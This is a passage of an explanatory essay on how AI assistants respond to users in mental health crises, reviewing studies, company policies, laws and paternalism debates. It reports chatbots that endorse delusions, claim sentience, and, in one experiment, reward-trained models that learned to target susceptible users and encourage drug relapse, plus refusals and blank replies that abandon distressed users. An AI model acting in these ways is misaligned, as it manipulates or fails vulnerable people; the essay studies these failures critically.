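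The ranking is less certain than the scores suggest. Longer replies satisfied more items, and Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote about 750 words, which is more than twice the usual length and may be more than a frightened person wants to read. Adjusting for length moved it from first to seventh place. The researchers also work at Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. Meta's models took the first three places, although a separate panel of AI judges produced almost the same ranking.

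### Signs that come out gradually

People often reveal distress in passing while asking for something else. Peart and colleagues tested this with three community mental health support workers from London. They wrote a conversation of 21 user messages about everyday things, such as what to cook or how to answer a friend. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, at three levels of seriousness. One mild sign was an apology for replying slowly after sleeping badly. The user gave either all five signs in the last message or one every few messages. Two of the support workers decided how strong a response each case needed, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside to deal with the user's safety first.

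| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least gently suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |

The support workers expected almost the same response either way, so the sharp drop for four of the models is a weakness. How serious it is depends partly on whether one shares the workers' standard, which required more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. GPT-5.5 almost never met that standard when the signs were spread out, but it suggested support in 71% of those conversations. Someone who values autonomy support might prefer a suggestion to an instruction, at least in milder cases. Grok 4.3's responses are harder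 to defend, since it ignored the distress completely in 57% of these conversations.

Peart and colleagues suggest that the gap between companies may come from differences in their guidelines. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should protect a user's interests and volunteer information the user would want. Under OpenAI's, an assistant was never to override what the user had asked for. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The researchers also tested the models without the safeguards that companies add to their products, and they scripted the user's messages, so when a model asked a caring question, it never got an answer.

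### Eating disorders

Someone with anorexia may ask for the kind of advice that magazines give everyone. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 real questions from an online eating disorder community to three open-weight models, which anyone can download. An AI judge scored each reply for seven kinds of harm, such as giving general diet advice to a vulnerable person or helping someone hide symptoms.

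The models received each question alone and also with short invented profiles of the person asking. With a profile, GLM-5.2 scored 82.8% for safety, Gemma 4 79.5% and Qwen3.6 67.7%. Without one, scores were six to eight points lower and high-risk replies were about twice as common, even though many of the questions contained slang that people outside these communities seldom use. When a profile mentioned an eating disorder, scores rose by 10 to 14 points. Such a mention helps only people who know they are ill and are willing to say so, and many people with anorexia don't see themselves as ill.

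Body size made the largest difference. For the same question, replies to people whose profiles listed a high body mass index were about 15 points less safe in two models and 25 points less safe in Qwen. The questions all came from an eating disorder community, and people of any size can have a dangerous eating disorder, so a doctor's usual reasons for advising some people to lose weight and not others may not justify this gap. Differences by sex and race were mostly under five points, with safer replies for women and for white users.

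These scores may overstate how safe the replies are. A clinician who checked a sample agreed with the AI judge 74% of the time, and when they disagreed, the judge had usually rated the reply as less risky. The three models also aren't the ones most people chat with. But in November 2025, Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all missed warning signs of eating disorders, mania and psychosis on teenage test accounts, though it acknowledged that companies had made progress on suicide. The group tested OpenAI's new version of ChatGPT for teenagers before and after its launch in August 2026 (Common Sense Media, *ChatGPT for Teens*) and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

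### Delusions and drug use

When someone has delusions, the danger is that an assistant will agree with them, because chatbots tend to flatter people. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. If Nadia asks whether her head teacher's emails contain hidden threats, an assistant that looks for them will probably report some, even if there are none.

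In 2026 Jared Moore and colleagues analyzed more than 390,000 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages. Because the study included only people who reported harm, it can show how such conversations develop but not how common they are. The same is true of a smaller exercise by Rein and colleagues, in which testers deliberately tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite misbehave over about 40 exchanges. The model reinforced delusions or psychosis in 10 of 20 conversations.

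Companies can reduce the problem considerably. An October 2025 update by OpenAI raised the share of replies that met the company's standard from 27% to 92% on its own set of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. In an example OpenAI published, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down, and asks whether the user could talk to someone they trust. It is unclear whether such a reply would persuade someone in Nadia's state.

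*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of conditions. The researchers turned 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios involving addiction, anorexia, depression, psychosis, suicide and homicide, and ran them with GPT-5 and three other models. Of the replies an AI judge classified, it rated 37% as making the simulated user's situation worse and 53% as improving it. The 37% figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because the scenarios came from cases that had ended badly. The judge also rated each reply without seeing the conversation before it.

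There is less evidence about drug use. In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users. One of them, playing a therapist, encouraged a man recovering from addiction to take the drug again because he seemed to want permission. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to this kind of manipulation, the models learned to target them and treated everyone else properly. The researchers had designed the training to test whether this would happen, and no company had released these models. But the result is troubling for someone like Owen, who wants help to stop at breakfast and by evening wants to hear that one more time won't matter. An assistant that always sides with the user's latest wish would help him stop in the morning and encourage him to use the drug that evening.

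Refusing to discuss drugs at all would fail him too. If he has just left a locked ward, he needs to know that heroin is now much more likely to kill him because his tolerance has fallen.

### When an assistant withdraws

An assistant can also fail people in crisis by withdrawing from the conversation. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients who revealed one risk factor after another, such as hopelessness or a past attempt. They rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. As the signs of risk accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking, whereas good clinicians do the opposite. Judd and colleagues cite research showing that asking about suicide doesn't put the idea into people's heads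 and may even reduce suicidal thoughts. They tested only one fairly small model from 2025, so larger assistants may not respond this way.

Rein and colleagues found a more extreme case in Claude Fable 5, which gave a blank final reply in 7.5% of their test conversations, apparently because of a filter. This happened in 34% of conversations with an increasingly agitated user and 13% of those about psychosis, but in under 1% of those about suicide planning. The filter seems to have reacted more to angry or chaotic language than to danger. The researchers couldn't tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, and people using Anthropic's own app may never have encountered it. Fable 5.1 gave a blank final reply in only 1.7% of conversations.

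A fixed message with a phone number is better than no reply, but it can also end the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz report that, as of February 2026, Google's policy for Gemini was to show crisis resources without continuing the conversation when a message seemed likely to concern suicide or self-harm, while OpenAI's was to respond with empathy and direct people to professional care. They argue that cutting off the conversation may harm someone who has nobody else to talk to. Some people also avoid crisis lines because they fear a call will lead to police or an involuntary hold, and a user with that fear may stop writing when the number appears.

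Sending a crisis line number instead of a response seems likely to drive some people away, but these tests can't show how many, because they measured replies and not what real users did next. A crisis line can save a life, so an assistant could still give the number, say what usually happens when someone calls, and keep talking.

### Users who say it helped

Among the roughly 740 people in the Mental Health UK poll who had used a chatbot for their mental health, 66% found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

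Subtracting one number from the other wouldn't give the net effect, because people can't easily know what would have happened without the chatbot, a crisis avoided and a thought triggered aren't equally serious, and a poll can't include anyone who has died. The benefits are still too common to dismiss. In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 30 of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika said, without being asked directly, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide or had ended their suicidal thoughts.

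Better evidence comes from a randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues reported that, among 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, those who used it for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in. Most people who confide in a general-purpose assistant have no such supervision. The trial also excluded people who were actively suicidal, so Ruth couldn't have taken part.

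## What an AI assistant can do to protect a user

Suppose an assistant has correctly recognized that Ruth is in danger. It can reply well and let her decide what to do next, or the company that runs it can bring in other people. The table orders the options by how much control they take from the user.

| Act | Who decides | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Listening and asking directly about suicide | The assistant, though the user can decline to answer | Very little |
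| Offering options, such as a safety plan | The user | Very little |
| Urging a call to a crisis line | The user, under some pressure | Trust, if the advice feels like a brush-off |
| Declining a request | The assistant, under its company's rules | One thing the user wanted |
| Ending the conversation | The assistant or an automatic filter | Perhaps their only listener |
| Human review | The company | Privacy from strangers |
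| Telling a chosen contact | The company, with the user's earlier consent | Control over when that person finds out |
| Telling a parent | The company, if the accounts are linked | Control over whether a parent finds out |
| Telling emergency services | The company, or anyone an alert has reached | Possibly their liberty |

The order is only rough. Ruth might be much less upset by a message to a friend she had nominated than by an assistant that suddenly stopped answering.

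### Acts that stay within the conversation

Asking Ruth directly whether she is thinking of suicide carries little risk for her. But the conversation is less private than it feels, because the company that runs the assistant may scan it for signs of danger. If the assistant promises to keep her secret, the company may break that promise.

A safety plan is probably the best-supported option an assistant can offer a suicidal user. It is a short written list of the person's warning signs, ways to get through the worst hours and people to contact. In 2018 Barbara Stanley and colleagues compared 1,186 suicidal patients at veterans' emergency departments, who wrote a plan with staff and got follow-up phone calls, with 454 patients at similar hospitals who had usual care. Over six months, 3% of the patients with plans and 5% of those with usual care attempted suicide or began to. The researchers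 didn't assign patients at random, and the phone calls may have mattered as much as the plan. Nobody knows whether a plan written with an assistant would work as well.

An assistant can urge Ruth to contact a crisis line and still leave the decision to her. Callers tend to feel less suicidal by the end of a call. In a 2007 study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues, about 12% of the suicidal callers reached afterwards said, without being prompted, that the call had kept them from harming themselves. But studies of crisis lines rarely have a comparison group. Ruth may fear that a call will bring the police. In a later study of 491 calls from people at imminent risk, Gould's team found that counselors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter of the calls. That share is much lower among callers in general, and an honest assistant could tell Ruth both facts.

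Declining a request withholds one thing the user wanted and restricts nothing else. Refusing to give information about suicide methods is easy to defend, since respecting someone's choice doesn't require helping them carry it out. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to refuse a request that looks ordinary by itself when earlier messages suggest danger.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives a harder example. A user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. In the approved reply, the assistant suggests resting and talking to a professional or someone the user trusts, instead of looking for flights.

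This could easily be Nadia at the start of an episode. The refusal is a mild form of soft paternalism, because she could book the flight elsewhere within minutes. But a single excited message is weak evidence of mania, so the assistant could first ask how she has been sleeping and whether she has felt like this before.

Ending a conversation does not by itself protect the user. The 2025 *Model Spec* said that the assistant should never quit a conversation about mental health. In August 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, but told them not to do so if a user might be in immediate danger.

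### Sophie Rottenberg

All of these acts rely on the user to tell another person, and some users never do. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided her suicidal thoughts only to ChatGPT. She had quit her job as a health policy analyst in Washington in 2024 and spent the summer traveling. NPR reports that by the fall she was sleeping badly and anxious, which her parents put down to looking for work. Around Thanksgiving she first used the word "depression". She died by suicide in early February 2025.

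Months later, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which had acted as a therapist called Harry. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 lifeline, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

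Reiley may be right, since confiding in Harry could have relieved just enough pressure for her daughter to keep hiding her distress. But in a *New York Times* essay in August 2025, Reiley also considered whether her daughter hid her worst thoughts from her human therapist because a therapist might have had her committed. In that case, she might also have hidden them from ChatGPT if she had expected it to report her. The case is good evidence that giving someone a phone number can be too little, but it doesn't show whether an alert would have saved her.

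### How Trusted Contact works

In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adults choose in advance who should hear about a crisis. A user nominates one adult in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept. If the company's automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation.

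Trained reviewers then look at the situation, and if they agree that it may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or in the app. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety*, the message says that the user has discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks the contact to reach out. It includes a link to advice on having that conversation, but no quotations or transcript.

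Trusted Contact respects users' choices by letting them pick the person, telling them beforehand what could happen, and warning them before it contacts anyone else. They can also remove the contact at any time, so the feature binds them much less than a self-binding directive would. Ruth could nominate a friend in March and remove her in the worst week of May. Her decision in May would override the one she made in March, which someone who wanted protection from their state of mind in a crisis may regret.

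Reviewers aim to finish within an hour. An hour would be quick enough for someone who writes about suicide for months, as Rottenberg did, but too slow for the many survivors in Deisenhammer's study whose crisis had lasted only minutes before the attempt.

No trial has tested whether these alerts prevent suicide attempts. The closest evidence comes from Cheryl King and colleagues, who randomly assigned 448 suicidal teenagers in psychiatric hospitals to usual care, with or without a team of caring adults whom the teenagers had nominated. Staff trained these adults and phoned them every week for three months. After 11 to 14 years, two of the 223 teenagers with a team had died of any cause, compared with 13 of the 225 without one. This is encouraging, although the original trial found no effect on suicide attempts. A single message from a company also gives a friend far less help than the weekly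 calls gave these adults.

The main practical problem is that few people may know about the feature. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), Rhitu Chatterjee reported that she, her editor and several other users had never seen a prompt about it. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. When they asked ChatGPT's voice mode about the feature, it first suggested that they were thinking of another app. OpenAI said that the feature didn't yet work with voice, that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to users in distress, and that adoption was good, but it gave no adoption numbers.

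Wilcox would prefer the company to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. That seems right, because someone in a crisis would find it hard to work through a settings menu. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts, found the steps simple but thought they would be harder if she were very upset. She runs support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, and members told her they wanted to choose a contact while thinking clearly.

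Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubts that a chatbot's prompt will persuade people to nominate a contact if they have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Many of them, like Ruth, believe they are a burden, and nominating a contact means asking someone to take on part of that burden.

### Alerting parents and emergency services

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can get an alert when ChatGPT's systems detect acute distress. The teenager doesn't choose who receives it, so they have less control than an adult using Trusted Contact. Most parents would want to know, and most could help. But some teenagers are in distress because of what happens at home, and an alert could make things worse for them. Letting teenagers nominate a second adult, as King's team did, would reduce this risk, but OpenAI offers Trusted Contact only to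 adults.

Companies have been more reluctant to involve the police. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might report threats against other people to law enforcement but was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if a user under 18 was suicidal, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities.

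In 2017 Facebook began using AI to find posts that suggested suicidal intent, and its staff could ask local emergency services to check on the person. After a year the company reported about 3,500 such checks, but not how those people fared. An ambulance crew may save someone who has already begun an attempt, but sending armed police can put the person in danger. By the *Washington Post*'s count, about a fifth of the people American police shot dead over the past decade had shown signs of mental illness.

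An alert can lead to detention even if the company never calls the police. Ruth's friend may panic and call them. A doctor who has never met Ruth may then hold her for days, which could increase the danger if she is the kind of patient doctors disagree about. OpenAI can limit what the alert discloses, but it can't control what the friend does next, so the advice linked in the message may matter as much as the message.

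### What the companies tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks its rules by authority. In the 2025 edition, no user or business could override the rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm. It also required the assistant to advise anyone in imminent danger to seek immediate help, and it applied whether users spoke plainly or only hinted. Acknowledging feelings and gently suggesting support was only a default, so users could tell ChatGPT to stop recommending therapy, but not to stop advising them to seek urgent help if their life was at risk.

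This distinction matters because people try to turn such advice off. In an interview with the psychiatrist Allen Frances, *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), Whiteside describes scripts that suicidal people share online for creating an AI therapist that never refers them to anyone.

OpenAI also limited what the assistant could do on its own. In one example, a user is frightened of somebody lingering outside their home. The assistant should tell the user to call emergency services, but the document labels it "overstepping" for the assistant to contact the police itself. Although this example is not about suicide, other rules in that edition also restricted independent action. The assistant could not share private information without explicit authorization, and it was to do nothing by default when two of the highest rules conflicted. Trusted Contact fits these limits fairly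 well, because the user gives permission beforehand and human reviewers approve the alert.

OpenAI keeps such decisions away from the model partly out of respect for autonomy. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one for its models to pursue independently.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the guidance now rests on values that include minimizing harm, faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to autonomy support.

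Under OpenAI's revised Model Spec, a model should consider what users might want after reflection, but shouldn't treat its own prediction as their decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the spec's warning that a model which privately decides what people really want risks "paternalism or worse". One of the spec's examples is a user who may later regret sending an angry email. If Nadia asked for help with another email to her head teacher, ChatGPT could point out that she might regret it next week, but couldn't refuse merely because it expected her to thank it later. The spec therefore rejects something much like Stone's "thank you" theory, at least for ordinary choices.

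Mowshowitz considers the new edition of OpenAI's rulebook similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. A suicidal adult who has asked for secrecy is a difficult case because minimizing harm and supporting agency seem to conflict. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the document.

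Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment and character than on rules. Under it, when someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favor autonomy. Suicide is legal in most countries, so that guidance alone would be alarming in a conversation with Ruth, but Claude is also meant to care about users' long-term wellbeing. Where life is at risk, Claude must refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business using it has instructed otherwise. Users can have Claude stop suggesting professional help only if there are no signs of risk.

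Under the constitution, Claude should prefer raising concerns or declining a task to taking drastic action on its own. So the two companies write very differently, but both want a model that speaks up when a user is in danger and leaves any action to the user.

### Rules for minors

Both companies give younger users less say. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 that put their safety ahead of other goals. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists subjects that call for extra care, including self-harm, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior. It also says models should neither talk down to teenagers nor treat them as adults. A 15-year-old who asks ChatGPT to tell nobody should therefore get a stronger push toward a trusted adult than Ruth would.

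Anthropic restricts its own Claude app to adults. Other businesses can build products on Claude for younger people, so the constitution tells Claude to adjust its answers when there are signs that a user is a minor, without jumping to conclusions from weak evidence.

Treating teenagers differently is easy to justify in principle. Mill excluded children from his argument for liberty, and parents already make many medical decisions for them. In practice, though, the assistant often has to guess a user's age. If it mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult loses some freedom but can usually correct the error. No one notices when it mistakes a teenager for an adult, and the teenager goes without the extra protection.

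### California's law and other rules in force

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not bots used only for things like customer service. A general-purpose assistant that remembers its users probably fits this definition, though a company could dispute it.

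The law requires companies that run such a chatbot to have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Companies must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI and, at least every three hours, remind the user of this and suggest a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

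From July 2027, companies must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made. This will produce useful data on how often the issue comes up, but not on what happened to the people referred. A chatbot that shows a phone number at every mention of sadness would therefore appear diligent, whether or not its referrals helped anyone.

New York has required operators of AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services since November 2025. Its definition of an AI companion is narrower, and the state attorney general enforces the law. Illinois bans companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, but the ban doesn't cover a general assistant that only listens. The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit someone's age or disability to distort their behavior in ways likely to cause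 serious harm.

None of these laws requires a company to tell a relative or the police that a user is suicidal. The American laws mostly require companies to give people a number to call, which companies were already doing.

### Whether liability makes assistants worse

Some critics think that even this much regulation will backfire. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh argue that if companies can be sued whenever a suicide follows a conversation with their chatbot, they will protect themselves by referring users to the 988 crisis line at the first mention of distress or by cutting them off. Users who already know the number, or who are ashamed, will then stop talking. Miers and Yeh add that people can speak candidly to chatbots because the companies generally don't contact the police, and that mandatory reporting would end this. They suggest that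 lawmakers consider shielding the companies from liability, much as Section 230 shields websites for what their users post.

*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint and proposes that assistants act more like "community helpers". These are teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians whom communities have long trained to notice warning signs, ask about them, calm the person down and help them find support they can accept. An assistant working this way would ask Ruth how much danger she is in and keep talking with her while they looked for a next step. It might help her rehearse a call to a crisis line, or find a peer group if she had hated an earlier call. It would tell her that trained people are more reliable than it is, and would recommend emergency care if she needed it, even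 if she objected.

This is close to what autonomy support would look like in a crisis. But the evidence that community helpers prevent suicide is weaker than their popularity suggests. In 2015 Danuta Wasserman and colleagues reported that training teachers in such a program did not significantly reduce suicide attempts in a trial with some 11,000 pupils in ten European countries. Teachers first have to notice that a pupil is in trouble, whereas Ruth has already told the assistant. The method could therefore work better here, but nobody has tested that yet.

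Kaveladze and colleagues want governments to protect a company from liability only if it can show that its product follows agreed guidelines for crisis support. This is better than protecting every company, because a careless one would get no protection. It would also suit some of the people proposing it. Half of the 14 authors work or recently worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention.

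In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that its systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but no one had stepped in. They asked the court to make the company automatically end conversations about suicide methods and tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family sees the fact that he followed none of those suggestions as a reason to tell someone else.

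The lawsuits also seem to have had some good effects. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued. It was already working on safety, so the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit led to the controls, but companies that expect to pay for failures have more reason to prevent them. Liability also hasn't made every company's answers blunt. OpenAI faces several of these lawsuits, but its stated policy is still to respond with empathy and keep the conversation open.

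Some suicide-prevention experts want strict limits on AI assistants without the coercive responses that critics fear. In the Frances interview, Whiteside says an assistant should always refuse to answer questions about suicide methods, repeatedly say that it is a machine, and push harder toward human contact as distress rises. She reasons that people in a suicidal crisis see only one way out and seldom realize that the feeling may pass within hours. She also wants companies to fund crisis services so that a chatbot can connect people directly to a counselor. Her coalition's letter to OpenAI and other companies urged them to avoid "carceral responses", such as sending the police.

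The worry about silence is still serious. In 2020 Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber studied 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent said they feared practical consequences, above all being hospitalized against their will.

Alerts could reduce the number of people an assistant protects if they discourage users from confiding in it. Suppose that 100 people confide in an assistant, talking alone leads 10 of them to help that protects them, and alerts would protect 5 more. If alerts lead a share *q* of the 100 to keep quiet, the assistant protects 15 × (1 − *q*) people, which is more than 10 only if *q* is below one third. In general, if talking alone protects *c* people and alerts would protect another *a* people, alerts do good overall only when *q* is less than *a* / (*a* + *c*). This assumes that those who keep quiet would have benefited as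 much as the others. Nobody has measured *a*, *c* or *q* for any assistant.

The formula favors alerts that users agree to in advance over compulsory reports to the police. People who chose their own contact have less reason to keep quiet, while police reports would frighten many more people and could end in detention. But an optional alert doesn't help a user who never signs up. Rottenberg hid her despair from everyone close to her and might well not have named a contact.

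## Whether an AI assistant faces a real conflict between welfare and respect

Many apparent conflicts between welfare and respect disappear once one considers responses between doing what a user asks and overriding them. An assistant can seem to have only bad options when a user confides only in it, as Sophie Rottenberg did. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) argues more generally that compliance may enable harm, while overriding the user undermines their autonomy. It criticizes current training methods for treating this as a choice between safety and autonomy and barely considering the responses in between.

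### A test for a real conflict

An assistant has to choose between a user's welfare and respect for that user only if some act meets four conditions:

1. The assistant can do it.
2. It would make the user better off.
3. It would fail to respect the user.
4. No respectful act would do the user as much good.

The same act has to meet all four. If sending the police to Ruth's home would make her more likely to die, concern for her welfare is no reason to send them. If asking her directly about suicide would help, the assistant can ask, because the question doesn't disrespect her.

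"Better off" has to mean better off as far as anyone can tell beforehand. An alert might turn out to have saved a user's life and still have been a bad decision given what was known at the time. Conflicts also vary in size, and the ones worth worrying about are those in which acting respectfully would leave a user much worse off. If an honest conversation would help Ruth almost as much as a lie, she loses very little when the assistant tells the truth.

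### Three ways of denying the conflict

A follower of Feinberg could say that Ruth's wish to die isn't really her own, so overriding it doesn't disrespect her. An assistant can't easily judge from typed messages whether the wish is her own. Even if it could, Ruth has made two choices, to die and to keep her wish secret, and she might lack capacity for only one of them.

People can have good reasons for secrecy. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used chatbots for emotional support. About a fifth had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One said that nobody could look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, if they went into hospital. A worry like this can be correct even if the person is wrong about whether their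 own life is worth living. The most common reason, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. In Ruth's case, this reason probably comes from the same depression as her wish to die. So illness may explain some requests for secrecy, but an assistant can't assume that it explains them all.

One could also deny the conflict by arguing that coercion doesn't help anyone. This is plausible for the judgment-call patients in Pittsburgh, but much less so for people who have attempted suicide within the past day. The argument also leaves out the many disrespectful acts that involve no coercion. For example, telling Ruth's sister against Ruth's wishes doesn't force Ruth to do anything, and evidence about locked wards can't show whether the sister would help.

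The last argument against a real conflict, that an assistant has no power over anyone, isn't true of every assistant. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* points out that general conversational AI can't contact emergency services or check that someone has followed a safety plan. This is true of a model that only writes replies, but the company that runs it can contact people, and some assistants can send email for their users. If Ruth had let one manage her inbox, it could write to her sister tonight.

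Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that paternalism can also be objectionable when nobody uses force. In one of Cornell's examples, a husband has his overworked wife's meetings moved, then turns up at her office and pulls her out of the door for a weekend of sailing. In another, the husband claims to respect her choices, but he hides her phone where she will forget it, gets their daughter to call and say she misses her, and fails to pass on work messages. Cornell thinks the second husband behaves worse, although his wife can resist him more easily. On this account, paternalism is wrong because it insults the other person by implying that she can't make good judgments for herself.

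The examples depend a lot on the couple being married, and staff who hold a patient down wrong her in ways that a nagging husband doesn't. Cornell accepts that coercion is often wrong for separate reasons. But the comparison shows that even an assistant that can't detain people can deceive and manipulate them. It could tell Ruth that her sister has been worried about her, without knowing whether that's true, because the lie might get her to phone.

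### Declining and interfering

Some supposed conflicts involve only a refusal to help, which restricts a person much less than alerting someone else does. If an assistant won't give Ruth dangerous information, she can still do everything she could do before she asked. But if the company alerts her sister, Ruth can't undo the disclosure, and her sister may call the police.

A refusal can still be paternalistic. Cornell quotes a definition by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin that covers omissions as well as actions. Roughly, a person acts paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment for someone else's, on a matter that is properly the other's to decide, because they think theirs is better. In one of Cornell's examples, a host who serves no dessert because the guests are getting a little overweight is paternalistic, but a host who does it to save money is not. Similarly, a company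 can decline to help anyone plan a suicide because it won't take part in one, without claiming to know better than the user.

An assistant's refusal is interference when it withholds information the user has a right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists withholding such information, along with lying and threatening force, among the clear cases of interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy. If Ruth asked from her hospital bed how to challenge her detention, an assistant that changed the subject for her own good would help keep her there.

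Declining to agree with a false belief isn't interference, because nobody has a right to another person's agreement. Humoring Nadia about her head teacher would mean not taking her seriously. Users also seem to want honesty. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rate seven qualities in a chatbot's emotional support, honesty about uncertainty and limitations ranked highest and emotional warmth lowest, although most people valued warmth too.

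A chatbot's refusal can hurt a user even when it is justified. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 users and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of chatbots refusing to engage with someone seeking support. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), the professionals gave an average rating of 4.1 and the users 3.6. Most of the examples came from online complaints, so typical refusals may be less harmful. Tang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which refusals left vulnerable users feeling abandoned.

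The wording of a refusal matters too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that some refusals implied the user was mentally ill. Early in 2024, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but two years later in 4% or fewer. Apologies aren't essential, but a curt refusal can sound like a rebuke to someone who is thinking of hurting themselves. An assistant can explain what it won't do and why, then ask what has happened.

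### Four cases with little real conflict

A woman with advanced cancer who lives where assisted dying is lawful might ask an assistant whether she would qualify. Even a hard paternalist would achieve little by refusing to answer, because she can easily look up the law, and the refusal would mainly show her that the assistant didn't trust her with the information.

The assistant doesn't have to decide whether she has capacity, because doctors will. In Oregon, for instance, two doctors must confirm that the patient is terminally ill and capable of deciding, and one must tell her about alternatives such as hospice care and pain control. An assistant can explain these steps without describing any method, and ask how she has been feeling. If she says she felt worthless long before the cancer, it should ask about that too. Velleman worries that merely having the option can burden a patient, which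 is a good reason for an assistant not to bring up assisted dying with someone who hasn't asked.

A user with anorexia who wants a diet plan is a harder case. The plan would harm her, but some paternalists would still let her diet because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they would interfere with people's mistakes about facts but not with their mistaken values. Even they can decline to write the plan, since declining doesn't stop her from dieting.

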